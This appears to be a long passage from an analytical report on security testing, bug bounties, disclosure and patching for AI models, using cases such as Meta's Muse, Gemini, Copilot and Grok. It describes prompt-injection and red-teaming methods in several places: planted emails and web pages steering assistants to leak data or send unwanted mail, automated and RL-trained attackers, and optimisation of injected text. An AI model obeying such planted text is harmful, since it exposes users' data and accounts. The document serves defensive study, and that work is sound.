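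Meta received another warning about missing checks shortly before it rolled out its support assistant. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Critical Meta Authorization Flaw Exposed Customer Support Emails*, the researcher Rony K. Roy reported a flaw in Meta's customer-support systems in January 2026 that could have exposed emails, chats and uploaded files. Meta finished fixing it by April, when attackers began taking over Instagram accounts through a different missing check.

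A test for the Instagram flaw could have looked like this:

```
create a test account with email A
    and no two-factor authentication

for each route in [website, app, support chat]:

    request a reset link to email A
    expect: the link arrives at A

    request a reset link to email B,
        connecting from the owner's usual city
    expect: refusal, and nothing arrives at B

    ask to add email B, then repeat the request
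    expect: refusal, and nothing arrives at B
```

The test has to cover every route because Meta blamed a bug in a "separate code path", so a test of the website alone might have passed. The tester's location also matters because the system might refuse a request just for coming from an unusual place, and nobody would notice that the address check was missing. The first request makes sure that the tool doesn't pass by refusing everyone.

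Software can rerun these tests after every change with very little effort. Three routes, five account actions and three kinds of requester (the owner, another user and someone who isn't signed in) give 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 basic cases.

Authorisation tests check rules that the developers already know about. In a penetration test, security specialists attack the running apps and servers as an intruder would, looking for weaknesses such as outdated components, exposed keys and leftover test settings. Microsoft's red team found that an AI service for processing video used an old version of FFmpeg, a common video program. A malicious file could make the server reveal information about Microsoft's internal systems. This was server-side request forgery, which Varonis later used in SearchLeak. Microsoft's red team published its example 17 months before SearchLeak became public, so a company can understand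 a type of flaw and still release another product that has it.

### Human red teams

In red-teaming, a company attacks its own product, or hires others to attack it, to find flaws before real attackers do. It overlaps with penetration testing, but a red team for an assistant also attacks the model and combines weaknesses in different parts of the product.

Microsoft's AI red team, set up in 2018, tested more than 100 generative AI products in over 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. In one operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions. It then planted text that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The first two steps depended on the model and the last on the system around it, so a test of either alone would have missed part of the attack.

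The team wrote those prompts by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often work as well as methods that use a model's internals to calculate the best wording, and real attackers rarely have access to those internals. A small team without much computing power can therefore imitate many real attackers fairly well. The results depend on who is on the team and how much time they have. A finding from one operation also doesn't show how often the same attack would succeed.

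Companies also have employees use a product before the public does, a practice called dogfooding. This is good at revealing accidents, such as an assistant deleting the wrong file, but less good at revealing attacks, because colleagues seldom send one another malicious invitations. Employees may also understand the product too well to notice what confuses others. Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025) recalls that many users of the Meta AI app did not realise that conversations they "shared" would appear in a public feed. Meta insisted this was not a bug, and an authorisation test would have found nothing wrong, but watching a few new users share a conversation might have revealed the problem.

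### Google's automated attackers

People at Google DeepMind found the first successful prompt injections against Gemini by hand. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), manual testing soon became impractical because Gemini's responses varied and new versions arrived quickly, so the team built programs that continuously attack past, current and future versions.

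These programs look for one planted text that works on many people. Let *u* be the user's request, *d* the private data in the conversation and *x* the planted text. *M*(*u*, *d*, *x*) is the model's output, and *A* is 1 if that output calls a tool that would send *d* to the attacker and 0 otherwise. The best planted text, *x*\*, is the one with the highest average success:

*x*\* = arg max over *x* of E[*A*(*M*(*u*, *d*, *x*), *d*)]

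The average covers requests and secrets that the attacker has never seen, as it would for someone sending the same email to a million people. The programs approximate it as follows:

1. The researchers fix a scenario, for example one in which the user asks for a summary of the last email and the conversation contains a passport number.
2. They generate 2,000 artificial conversations, each with a different history and a different secret, and set some aside for the final test.
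3. An attack program writes a text, tries it on 25 to 50 conversations at a time, and uses the results to improve it.
4. The researchers try the finished texts on 500 conversations the program has not seen, and record the success rate of the best one.

The tests used four attack programs. In one, a model writes attacks, and a second model criticises them and suggests improvements. Another adds random tokens and keeps those that make success more likely. A third keeps the texts whose results come closest to the tool call the attacker wants and refines them. The fourth adapts successful attacks to new scenarios and produces thousands of variations, mainly as training data for Gemini 2.5.

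Against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one of the first three programs found a text that worked on more than 70% of the test conversations in every scenario. One program came close to 100% in nearly all scenarios. These figures describe the best text each program found, so they can't be compared with the Gray Swan competition's averages over all attempts.

A low attack success rate can also reflect a model's limited ability rather than its resistance to attack. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) notes that two of the attacks worked less often on the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite than on the larger Flash. Google thought the likely reason was that the smaller model was less capable. A model that struggles to call tools correctly will also struggle to carry out an attacker's instructions, and it may become easier to exploit as it improves.

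The tests covered the model without the live product's safeguards, so they make Gemini look weaker than it is in use and cannot find mistakes in those safeguards. SafeBreach's notification attack, reported three months after Shi and colleagues published their paper, exploited the software that decided what a user's "yes" referred to.

### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker built to test Atlas, the company's web browser with a built-in assistant that can click and type. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, to train a language model to write prompt injections. The attacker sends a draft injection to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the assistant would have reasoned and what it would have done. The attacker then revises and retests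 the draft several times before settling on a final version. It has an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the assistant's full reasoning.

In one demonstration, an attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the assistant read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI says its assistants are designed to ask before sending email, but does not say whether that step was active in the demonstration.

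OpenAI's automated attacker found ways to steer the assistant through tens or hundreds of steps, and used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. This is good evidence that automated attackers can find attacks that human testers miss, but it doesn't show that they can replace human testers, because OpenAI did not report which human attacks the automated attacker missed.

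In response, OpenAI trained a new version of the assistant against these attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. OpenAI did not publish the attacks' success rates before and after these changes, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Atlas was already in use when the program found these attacks. Developers can keep running an automated attacker after release, but real users will already have been exposed to any gap it finds then.

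### Private bounties and staged release

In a private bug bounty, a company invites outside researchers to test a product and pays them for the flaws they find. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) mentions private tracks in which experienced researchers test unreleased features. Outside researchers bring skills and habits that the product's own team may lack. But they are few and have limited time, and a company that fears leaks may give them access to only part of the product.

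A staged release limits the harm from whatever the earlier tests missed. The company starts with fewer users or gives the assistant fewer powers, and expands only if nothing goes wrong. Meta limited what Muse could do much more than how many people could use it. Axios reported that users could restrict permissions to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time, and Meta says Muse uses a single-use card number for some purchases. Meta released Muse only in the US at first, but anyone there could sign up, and the app had 2.5 million downloads within 13 days.

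A small first stage usually reveals common failures but often misses rare ones. If a failure affects one user in 10,000, there is only about a 10% chance that it will appear in a trial with 1,000 users. Deliberate attacks are even harder to find this way, because criminals have much less reason to study a product with 1,000 users than one with millions.

The company also has to watch for the right signs. Meta's support assistant began with limited powers too, yet the Instagram attack lasted 44 days. The number of reset links sent to addresses not on the account should have stayed at zero, and an alert on the first such link could have ended the attack that day.

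### Which test would have found which flaw

This table matches five known flaws to the practice most likely to have found each. It relies on hindsight, which makes every flaw look easier to find than it was.

| Flaw | Most likely practice | What the tester would have done | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram recovery | Authorisation test | Request a reset link to an address not on file and expect refusal | Very high |
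| Gemini notifications | Threat model, then human red-teaming of the finished product | Plant text in a message and check what the user's "yes" approves | Moderate |
| EchoLeak | Penetration test of the page that shows replies | Check whether any allowed domain will fetch an outside address | Moderate |
| Muse Mac token | Penetration test of the Mac app | Change each hidden setting and watch where the token goes | High |
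| Muse virtual machine (the SEV-2 flaw) | Bug bounty | Not public | Low |

The Instagram entry depends least on hindsight, because a recovery tool's main security requirement is to send links only to the right person. A careful tester would have tried a wrong address even without knowing about the attack.

Gemini's flaw was much harder to anticipate. After the calendar attacks, Google had added a check on users' replies. To find the new flaw, testers had to think of notifications as a source of attacks and then defeat that check. Automated attackers might have found it if Google had run them against the finished product.

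To find EchoLeak, a tester would have had to suspect that a trusted Microsoft service could pass data on, and also to find a kind of link that Copilot's filter missed. Either weakness alone might have seemed minor, but a red team trying to steal an email would have had more reason to combine them.

A routine search of the finished app for leftover test settings could have found the Mac setting. But the tester might have given it a low priority, because an attacker needed malware on the computer first. The tester also had to know that the stolen token could control a linked iPhone to see why the setting mattered.

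The virtual machine entry mostly records what happened, since an outside researcher found that flaw through Meta's bug bounty after release. Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026) adds that SEV-2 is Meta's third-highest severity level.

In at least three of the five cases, testing the ordinary software would have been the quickest way to find the flaw. Five well-known cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that a company can test its model extensively against attacks and still miss simple mistakes elsewhere. MIT Technology Review made a similar point about the Instagram takeovers in the title of a June 2026 article, *The Meta hack shows there's more to AI security than Mythos*. Mythos is an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, and a company can prepare for attackers who use such models while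 its own support tool still lets people take over accounts just by asking.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed how the industry used the term "red-teaming". They considered the practice valuable, but wrote that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They proposed a list of questions for anyone planning such an exercise. A company's statement that it "red-teamed" its assistant means little unless it also explains who attacked which parts of the product and for how long.

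### What Muse's record shows

Meta used most of these practices on Muse. Sheasha wrote that employees had used Muse since early 2026, which "didn't always work out as planned". Meta had also improved it through automated red-teaming and a private bounty, Sheasha wrote. Human red teams also tested it. Koebler reported that the virtual machine escapes engineers rushed to fix before launch were serious enough that Mark Zuckerberg heard about them. Koebler's source said that managers wanted the fixes made without delaying the release.

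Serious flaws still became public quickly. Wardle disclosed the Mac flaw 13 days after launch. The Information reported the virtual machine flaw on day 17, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). NebuSec published its exploit chain on day 73, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, emphasised that it needed only one malicious web page.

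Some of this would happen to a well-tested product too, because many more people examine software after its release. Suppose that finding a certain flaw takes an average of 2,000 hours of searching, and that each hour has the same chance of success. The probability of finding it within *h* hours is then

1 − e^(−*h*/2,000)

With 500 hours of testing before release, the chance of finding the flaw is 22%. If outside researchers then spend 5,000 hours on the product in its first weeks, their chance of finding it is 92%. These numbers are invented, but Muse's popularity and Meta's large rewards probably did attract far more attention than any private programme could.

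This explanation fits the kernel flaw in NebuSec's chain better than it fits the hidden Mac setting or the secrets in shared-chat addresses, both of which a short checklist could have covered. Columbus notes that the Mac app came out nine days after Muse, so months of testing the original product may have done little for the app. Muse's record is therefore some evidence that testing can't work, but stronger evidence that Meta tested some parts much more thoroughly than others.

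Nobody outside Meta can judge how well the testing worked overall, because companies seldom publish the flaws they catch. The virtual machine escapes are known only because somebody leaked internal documents. If Meta's testers missed five serious flaws, the public would see the same five whether the testers had caught 200 others, which would be a good result, or only five, which would be a bad one.

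Companies could estimate what they have missed by having two teams test the same product separately. If the first team finds *n*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, the total is roughly

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

If two teams find 20 and 15 flaws, with five in common, the estimated total is 60. Together they have found 30, so about 30 remain. This method, which biologists use to count animals, assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, so the true number remaining is probably higher. Even 30 would be a good reason to postpone a launch.

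### The case for independent testers

Outsiders were the first known to find each of the five flaws in the table, partly because companies keep quiet about flaws they catch themselves. Outside testers also have advantages over a product team, which has a launch date to meet and is likely to share its designers' assumptions about what users will do. An outside firm has less reason to rush for the launch or accept those assumptions.

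An outside tester is not completely independent if the company pays it and decides what it may examine. The company may also hire talented outside experts. MIT Technology Review consulted Bo Li, a co-founder of the security startup Virtue AI, as an outside expert on the Instagram attack. Within weeks, Li and two co-founders were joining Meta, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). This may well have made Meta's products safer, but it left fewer experts free to criticise them.

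The company also needs to ask the tester the right question. In *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the outside firm Irregular measured how well the model that powers Muse could attack other systems, for example by finding flaws in code. Meta's own *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) concluded two months before Muse's launch that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" in every area of its safety framework, which includes biological weapons and cyberattacks. Such results help a company decide whether criminals could misuse a model, but they can't reveal a leftover setting in a Mac app.

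*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a review closer to what a consumer assistant needs. The company spent 12 weeks reviewing a system that lets AI features work on WhatsApp messages without Meta being able to read them. It found 28 issues, including eight high-severity ones. In one, a server gave proof of which software it was running, but the system did not guarantee that the proof was recent, so an old proof might hide a later change.

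Meta plans to let selected security firms audit the source code of Muse's Confidential VM, which will depend on similar proofs. With the source code, they can find flaws that outsiders might need months to discover. To judge the result, users would need to know which parts the auditors examined, since an audit of the VM would not cover the Mac app.

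## How flaws are reported, and who is paid for what

An outsider who finds a flaw in an assistant can report it privately, publish it, sell it or use it. Companies try to encourage private reporting with bug bounties, which pay for reports under stated rules, and with promises not to sue. In return they usually ask for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder keeps the flaw secret until the company has fixed it or an agreed deadline has passed.

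### The path of a report

Sandeep Hodkasia reported a flaw in Meta AI that let users of the chatbot read one another's prompts, and the reporting process went about as well as it can. The dates below come from Malwarebytes, and the rules come from Meta's *Terms & conditions* and its description of the programme's scope.

1. Discovery: Researchers must use test accounts, or accounts whose owners have agreed in writing. Anyone who comes across a stranger's data by accident must stop, tell Meta what they saw and delete it.
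2. Submission: Hodkasia filed the report on 26 December 2024. Meta takes reports through a form, one flaw at a time.
3. Triage: Staff decide whether the report describes a security flaw, whether the programme covers it, and whether someone else reported it first.
4. Reproduction: Staff repeat the researcher's steps to see whether the flaw is real.
5. Severity: They estimate how much harm it could do, to how many people, and how easily.
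6. Fix: Meta fixed the bug on 24 January 2025, 29 days after the report, and said it had found no evidence of abuse.
7. Payment: Hodkasia received $10,000.
8. Publication: The story came out in July 2025, almost six months after the fix.

Few reports earn a payment. Meta received nearly 10,000 in 2024 and paid a total of $2.3 million for about 600 of them, according to SecurityWeek (2025). The average payment was about $3,800, far below the maximums that companies advertise.

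### Where assistants strain the process

Hodkasia's bug was easy to reproduce because the server returned the same wrong answer every time. A prompt injection may work on one attempt and fail on the next. If it works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, an employee who tries it ten times has a 40% chance of seeing it succeed. They would need 59 tries for a 95% chance. Under its *Copilot Bounty Program*, Microsoft accepts only flaws that researchers can reproduce on the latest version. It also asks for the conversation's ID, which should at least help staff find the original exchange.

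The same variability makes it hard to tell whether a company has fixed a flaw. In 2026, the security company Adversa AI found a technique that got around Gemini's safety rules. The technique's success rate fell sharply between June and August, but Adversa AI says in *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) that it cannot tell whether Google changed its filters, its model or both.

Duplicate reports are also difficult to handle, because companies normally pay only the first person to report a flaw, but thousands of different texts may exploit the same weakness in a model. At Meta's top rate for a prompt injection against Muse, paying for all 8,648 successful attacks in the Gray Swan competition would have cost over $1.1 billion. A company therefore has to count many wordings as one flaw. But if it counts every injection as the same flaw, researchers have no reason to look for a second one. Microsoft's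 programme excludes categories of flaw for which the company is already "investigating broad mitigations", and a strict reader could apply that to prompt injection in general.

Researchers and companies also disagree about what counts as a flaw. In late 2024, Johann Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* that planted text could make Grok, xAI's assistant, leak user data through an image address. Rehberger answered xAI's questions for several weeks, and the company then closed all the reports as "Informational", according to a passage Willison quotes in a piece of the same title. By then, other vendors had patched the same kind of leak.

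Most programmes now accept only flaws that harm someone other than the tester. Google (2023) accepted injections that a victim cannot see and that change the victim's account, and treated jailbreaks in the tester's own session separately. The same wording appears in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. The test is sensible for an assistant that forwards somebody's mail, but it works less well when an assistant gives a user false information that a stranger planted, since the account is unchanged and the company can call the answer an ordinary mistake.

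More than one company may be responsible for a flaw. Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, even if they found them in Copilot. An outsider often can't tell whether the model or the software around it failed, so one company may forward the report to the other, which may send it back.

### What each company pays for

| Programme | Top payments | Examples of what it excludes |
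|---|---|---|
| Meta, for Muse | $300,000 for escaping the virtual machine; $130,000 for a prompt injection affecting one user | Social engineering (under Meta's general rules) |
| OpenAI, security bounty (2025) | $100,000 for exceptional critical flaws | Jailbreaks |
| Google, for AI products | $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data, or $30,000 with bonuses; $15,000 for data theft | Jailbreaks |
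| Microsoft, for consumer Copilot | $30,000, with more at its discretion | Injections that affect only the tester; leaked system prompts |
| Anthropic, model-safety bounty (2025) | $25,000 for a universal jailbreak | Jailbreaks that work on only a few questions |

Reward programmes differ in which flaws they cover. Tricking an assistant into leaking a stranger's mail exposes a security flaw, and getting it to describe a weapon exposes a safety flaw, though the same trick can sometimes do both. In 2025, Anthropic offered a reward for a jailbreak that could get past its safeguards on biological and similar weapons across many questions. OpenAI and Google direct reports of such jailbreaks away from their security programmes.

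Meta's bounty for Muse is the largest offered for attacks on a personal assistant. Sheasha announced it on launch day, when Meta opened the previously private bounty to everyone. Its top category covers reaching Meta's production services or internal networks from Muse, according to the bounty page quoted by Koebler. The $130,000 for a prompt injection matches the most Meta pays for taking over a Facebook or Instagram account. This is reasonable because someone who controls a person's Muse may be able to read their mail as well as their messages.

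Meta set its earlier prices more cautiously. A version of its *Payout guidelines* from before Muse's launch offers at most $5,000 for "prompt smuggling" and $20,000 for triggering privileged or dangerous actions, though access to private user content could already earn $130,000. The guidelines reduce payouts for anything that makes a flaw harder to exploit or less harmful, so few researchers are likely to receive the maximum.

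Google set up a separate programme for AI flaws in October 2025. The $20,000 payment is for flagship products, and the same attack on a standard product earns up to $15,000, SecurityWeek reported. One panel reviews each report under both the security and the abuse rules and pays the higher reward, so researchers don't have to argue over which category a flaw belongs in. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* says Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws until then. In 2024 alone, Google paid nearly $12 million for flaws of all kinds.

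Microsoft's awards depend on how a flaw is classified and how well it is reported. For example, a malicious link might make Copilot send a user's email to a stranger. If Microsoft rates that flaw critical, a high-quality report could earn $8,000 as "inference manipulation", the category whose name best fits prompt injection, or $12,000 as information disclosure. If the attack also tricks a Microsoft server into fetching an outside address, the maximum is $20,000. Microsoft pays only the highest applicable award. A poorly written report of the same information disclosure earns $4,000.

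### Legal protection and its limits

Computer-crime laws make security research risky even for well-meaning researchers. The main American one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access without authorisation, so Meta's terms authorise testing of the products they cover. Meta promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules or complain to the police about them, and the promise extends to accidental violations made in good faith. It also waives any of its other terms of service that would forbid the research. Microsoft has a separate legal safe harbour for its bounties, and OpenAI and Anthropic make similar promises for research that follows their policies.

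Meta alone decides whether a researcher complied. Its promise does not bind anyone else, and if a third party sues, Meta offers only to make known that it had authorised the work. This limit matters more for assistants than for most software, because a test of Muse's mail connector may send requests to Google's servers, which Meta cannot authorise anyone to attack. A careful researcher would need permission from both companies or have to stop where the data leaves Meta's systems.

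### A bounty, a public warning and an unanswered report

Hodkasia's report can be compared with two from 2026 that went differently.

| | Meta AI prompts | Muse Mac app | Grok data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | 26 December 2024 | None known | 3 June 2026 |
| Publication | July 2025 | 21 September 2026 | 20 August 2026 |
| Fix | 24 January 2025 | By 22 September 2026 | Still worked on 19 August 2026 |
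| Public before the fix | Nothing | Working demonstration code | The technique, without the working text |
| Company's account | No evidence of abuse | Practical risk "quite low" | None published |

Patrick Wardle, who found the hidden setting in Muse's Mac app, posted a warning on X with code that demonstrated the attack. Tech Times UK's *'I'd Never Use Muse'* (2026) quotes the words "Please don't install" from his message. Wardle argued that the flaw made it trivial to turn Muse into a backdoor. Qureshi (2026) reports in *Muse Mac App Security Flaw Allows Hackers to Exploit the AI Agent* that David Singleton of Meta thanked Wardle for the report but called the practical risk "quite low". Wardle confirmed Meta's fix on 22 September, according to Columbus.

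Neither Qureshi nor Tech Times UK mentions an earlier private report. Muse's bounty had been open for 13 days, and its terms include a request for reasonable time before publication, so Wardle probably gave up any claim to a payment. Publishing the flaw warned users when the app was four days old, but it also gave criminals working code before there was a fix. The quick repair is weak evidence that publicity works better than a private report, because deleting one setting is easy and Meta might have done it as fast after a private report.

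Adversa AI found that a malicious web page could make Grok send out a user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts when the user asked for a summary of the page. It reported the flaw privately to xAI and xAI's bounty programme on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details and no date for a fix. Adversa wrote again on 4 and 10 August and received no answer. It reproduced the attack on 19 August and published its findings the next day, leaving out the text an attacker would need.

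SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), citing Ars Technica, also reported that Grok was still leaking data. Arntz's *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) reported on 25 August that xAI had taken no action. None of these accounts includes an explanation from xAI, which may have been working on a fix privately. Adversa gains from the publicity because it sells a product that it says blocks such attacks. But it documented its attempts to reach xAI, and xAI could easily disprove a false claim that the attack still works.

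Whether Adversa waited long enough by publishing after 78 days depends on the standard used. Meta gives researchers no fixed deadline for flaws in its own products. When it finds a flaw in someone else's software, it expects a reply within 21 days and a fix within 90, and otherwise reserves the right to publish. Ninety days from Adversa's report would have been 1 September, so Adversa published 12 days before that deadline. But it had gone more than two months without hearing how xAI meant to fix the flaw, and Meta's policy can allow earlier publication when a vendor doesn't respond.

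Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave Meta 90 days to fix a WhatsApp flaw before publishing it. The team reported the flaw in September 2025 and published it after Meta delivered a partial fix in November, according to Neowin's *Meta has fixed the WhatsApp security bug discovered by Google*. Without a deadline, the vendor decides how long users remain exposed and uninformed. Varonis waited about eight months for Microsoft to patch CoSnitch.

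A fixed deadline can be too short if repairing an assistant requires retraining its model. It suits the Grok flaw better, because a company can restrict which addresses an assistant opens without changing the model.

### Why thieves kept the Instagram method

Meta disabled the tool about two months after the first reported discussion of the Instagram method on Telegram. No source mentions anyone reporting the method through the bounty program in that time, but someone may have, since Meta doesn't publish the reports it rejects.

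Money partly explains why hackers used the flaw instead of reporting it. Meta's guidelines offer up to $130,000 for an account takeover, but Meta would probably have paid less for this method because it failed on accounts with two-factor authentication. The hackers behind one video claimed to have taken usernames worth more than half a million dollars, nearly four times the maximum bounty. If a good username sells for $5,000, a thief can match that maximum with 26 sales and keep selling, while Meta would pay a bounty only once. By late May 2026, Meta had paid about $2.0 million in bounties that year across all its products.

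Those resale figures are unconfirmed, and thieves risk prison, have to find buyers, and lose their income when the company fixes the flaw. For most people who found the flaw, even $10,000 paid legally would have been better. The prices explain why thieves did not report it, but not why no honest researcher found it first.

The programme's rules may have discouraged some people from reporting the flaw. Meta lists "social engineering" as out of scope and names it among the main reasons for closing a report as invalid. Someone who thought they had talked a chatbot into handing over an account could easily have decided that this was social engineering. Meta later explained that the system had failed to compare two email addresses, which is an ordinary bug that should have qualified. Anyone who had first tried the method on a stranger's account had also broken the rules and could no longer count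 on legal protection.

A higher bounty would probably persuade few established thieves to report flaws, since they can sell names repeatedly and already know the buyers. It could still lead more researchers to test the recovery tool. Any of them could have found the flaw with two email addresses and an account of their own. Meta could also state plainly that getting its support assistant to do something it shouldn't is a reportable flaw.

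### Why there is no complete public record

Software engineers track known flaws with CVE identifiers, such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak. Each identifier contains a year and a serial number, so researchers, vendors and companies' security teams can be sure they mean the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the catalogue. Hundreds of approved organisations assign the identifiers, including many vendors that do so for flaws in their own products.

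The catalogue mainly helps people find out whether the software they run needs an update. The vendor of a cloud assistant usually updates it for everyone at once, so customers have nothing to install and the vendor has little reason to assign a CVE number. In 2024, Microsoft began issuing CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to act. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both have one. Less serious flaws may still get none, and other companies follow their own policies. Comparing assistants by their CVE counts would therefore penalise the companies that disclose the most.

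Prompt injection also fits the vulnerability catalogue poorly because an entry normally names the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw. An assistant's vendor may block one wording of an attack, then switch on a new filter, and retrain the model some weeks after the first change. The attack may only become rarer, so there may be no single version that fixes it.

Incident databases fill part of the gap, but less precisely. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), whose summary is labelled "AI generated", records the Grok flaw as unpatched. The entry describes the theft of "user data including passwords", but Adversa's list of what Grok leaked contains no passwords. SC Media's report on Grok mentions a different attack that week in which Copilot leaked a password, and the OECD entry may combine the two. The entry also links the flaw directly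 to harm, although Adversa reported only a demonstration, so counting real victims from such entries would give too high a total.

### A proposal for shared reporting

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that reporting for general-purpose AI lags far behind reporting for ordinary software. The paper brings together specialists in security, machine learning, law and policy, and makes three proposals:

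- Researchers should use a standard form for AI flaws and follow common rules of engagement, so that companies can reproduce and sort reports more easily.
- AI companies should run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws, including safety problems that security bounties reject, and protect good-faith researchers from legal action.
- A coordinating body should pass each report to every company and organisation the flaw may affect.

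The proposed coordinating body would help when one technique works on several companies' assistants, a problem that bounties do little to address. Adversa's technique worked on both Grok and Gemini, but Adversa didn't report it to Google, because on Gemini it produced a jailbreak and Google's programme excludes those. Google therefore had no private warning about a method that had made Grok leak data. With a coordinator, Adversa could have filed one report and let each company work out what the technique could do to its own product.

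A wider programme would also bring in more reports, and triage already takes a lot of work. If Meta pays for only 6% of the reports it receives now, inviting people to report every biased or false answer could make serious flaws harder to find. A standard form would help with sorting, but language models make forms easy to fill in. A company could limit the volume by accepting safety reports without paying for them, or by asking for evidence that a failure recurs.

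Sharing also increases the chance of a leak. If eight companies each have a 2% chance of leaking a report before they fix the flaw, the chance that at least one does is about 15%. The coordinator's files would also be an attractive target for thieves. These risks are worth taking for a flaw that criminals are likely to find anyway, but less so for one that took months of expert work to find. A coordinator could reduce the risks by first sending each company only enough detail to test its own product.

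With legal protection, the worry is that criminals will claim to be researchers when caught. Meta's terms already address this by excluding intentional access to other people's data from protection. The same condition would work for most tests of assistants, since researchers can send planted emails to their own accounts.

Parts of the proposal have since become practice. Google's joint panel for security and abuse reports and Meta's payments for prompt injection both widen what researchers can report, though neither company has said it was following the paper. In early 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many companies, published a model safe harbour for good-faith AI research that its customers can adopt. Progress on coordinating reports across vendors has been slower. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software flaws affecting several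 vendors for decades, published a note in April 2025 on two jailbreaks that worked on assistants from many of the largest AI companies. This shows that an existing body can coordinate reports of at least some AI flaws. But the center relies on vendors to cooperate, and a coordinator that cannot compel a reply might have had no more success with xAI than Adversa did.

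## Patching an assistant and telling the people affected

Once a company accepts that a reported flaw is real, it can remove the capability the attacker misused, block the specific text the researcher sent, or choose a fix in between. Removing the capability is the strongest fix and blocking the text is the weakest, but both are quick. The fixes in between take longer.

### Six kinds of repair

The table is ordered from strongest to weakest. The times are rough estimates for preparing and deploying a change on the company's own servers.

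| Repair | Example | Time to reach everyone | What an attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the power | Meta disabled its Instagram recovery tool | Minutes to hours | Other tools |
| Add a check in code | Google made Gemini ask for confirmation before sensitive actions | Days to weeks | Getting around the check |
| Close an exit | OpenAI shut down the package store that ChatGPT accounts shared | Hours to weeks | Other exits, or damage inside the account |
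| Retrain the model | OpenAI trained the assistant in its Atlas browser on attacks found by its automated attacker | Weeks to months | New kinds of text |
| Add or improve a classifier | Google improved Gemini's classifier after the notification attacks | Days to weeks | Text the classifier misses |
| Block known texts | Microsoft's Bing Chat ended a session when a user typed certain prompts | Minutes to hours | New wording, or the same text on a web page |

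Taking a power away from the assistant, checking an action in code and blocking a route by which data can leave can work even when planted text completely misleads the model. The other repairs only make the text less likely to reach the model or mislead it. But this ranking is a rule of thumb, because a badly designed check may protect users less than a good classifier. SafeBreach, for example, got around one of Google's checks by having the user say yes to a different question.

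Stronger fixes tend to disrupt users more. When Meta switched off its recovery tool, legitimate owners also lost a way back into their accounts. A company can limit this disruption by disabling a feature at once and restoring it later with a proper check, as Meta promised to do.

A change on the server can reach every user at once, but a flaw in an installed app remains until each copy is updated. Meta removed the hidden setting from Muse's Mac app within a day, but the setting remained on any Mac still running the old version. If half the remaining old copies of an app are updated each week, about 6% are still vulnerable after four weeks. The company can speed this up by having its servers refuse old versions, but this locks some people out until they update.

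Changing only the app does not fix a flaw on the server. Hackers accused Meta of changing only the app in its first Instagram fix, but Meta's version of events contradicts this.

Distributing a patch is seldom the slowest step. Microsoft took about five months to patch Reprompt and eight to patch CoSnitch, two attacks on the consumer version of Copilot, even though it could change much of that product on its own servers.

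A patch also does not undo what an attacker has already done. SafeBreach had Gemini create a task that read the user's messages every evening, and a better classifier for incoming text would not necessarily delete that task. After an attack, the company may have to search for planted memories and scheduled tasks, and users may have to revoke the access keys for every connected service.

### How many clean trials a repair needs

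Testers can check Meta's promised repair with a few requests, because code that compares two email addresses should give the same answer every time. A repair to a model's behaviour changes how likely a failure is, so testers need many trials to show that failures are rare.

If *n* independent attacks on the repaired assistant all fail, the 3/*n* limit applies again. It comes from setting the chance of such a clean run, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for the true success rate *p*:

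*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that attacks succeed less than 0.1% of the time, testers need about 3,000 trials without a success. If one attack succeeds, they need about 4,700 trials.

Showing that a patch had some effect takes far fewer trials. If an attack used to work 5% of the time and the patch changed nothing, the chance of 59 failures in a row would be less than 5%. But even after 59 failures, the true success rate could still be almost 5%. A researcher who retests a fix a few dozen times without a successful attack may have shown only that the attack has become rarer.

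The trials also don't measure resistance to other kinds of attack. An assistant that resists the same email 3,000 times may still fall for a reworded version, as the PIGuard filter did. Testers could run 3,000 trials for each of the 27 strategies in the Gray Swan competition, or 81,000 in total, and still learn little about how the assistant would respond to a strategy outside those 27.

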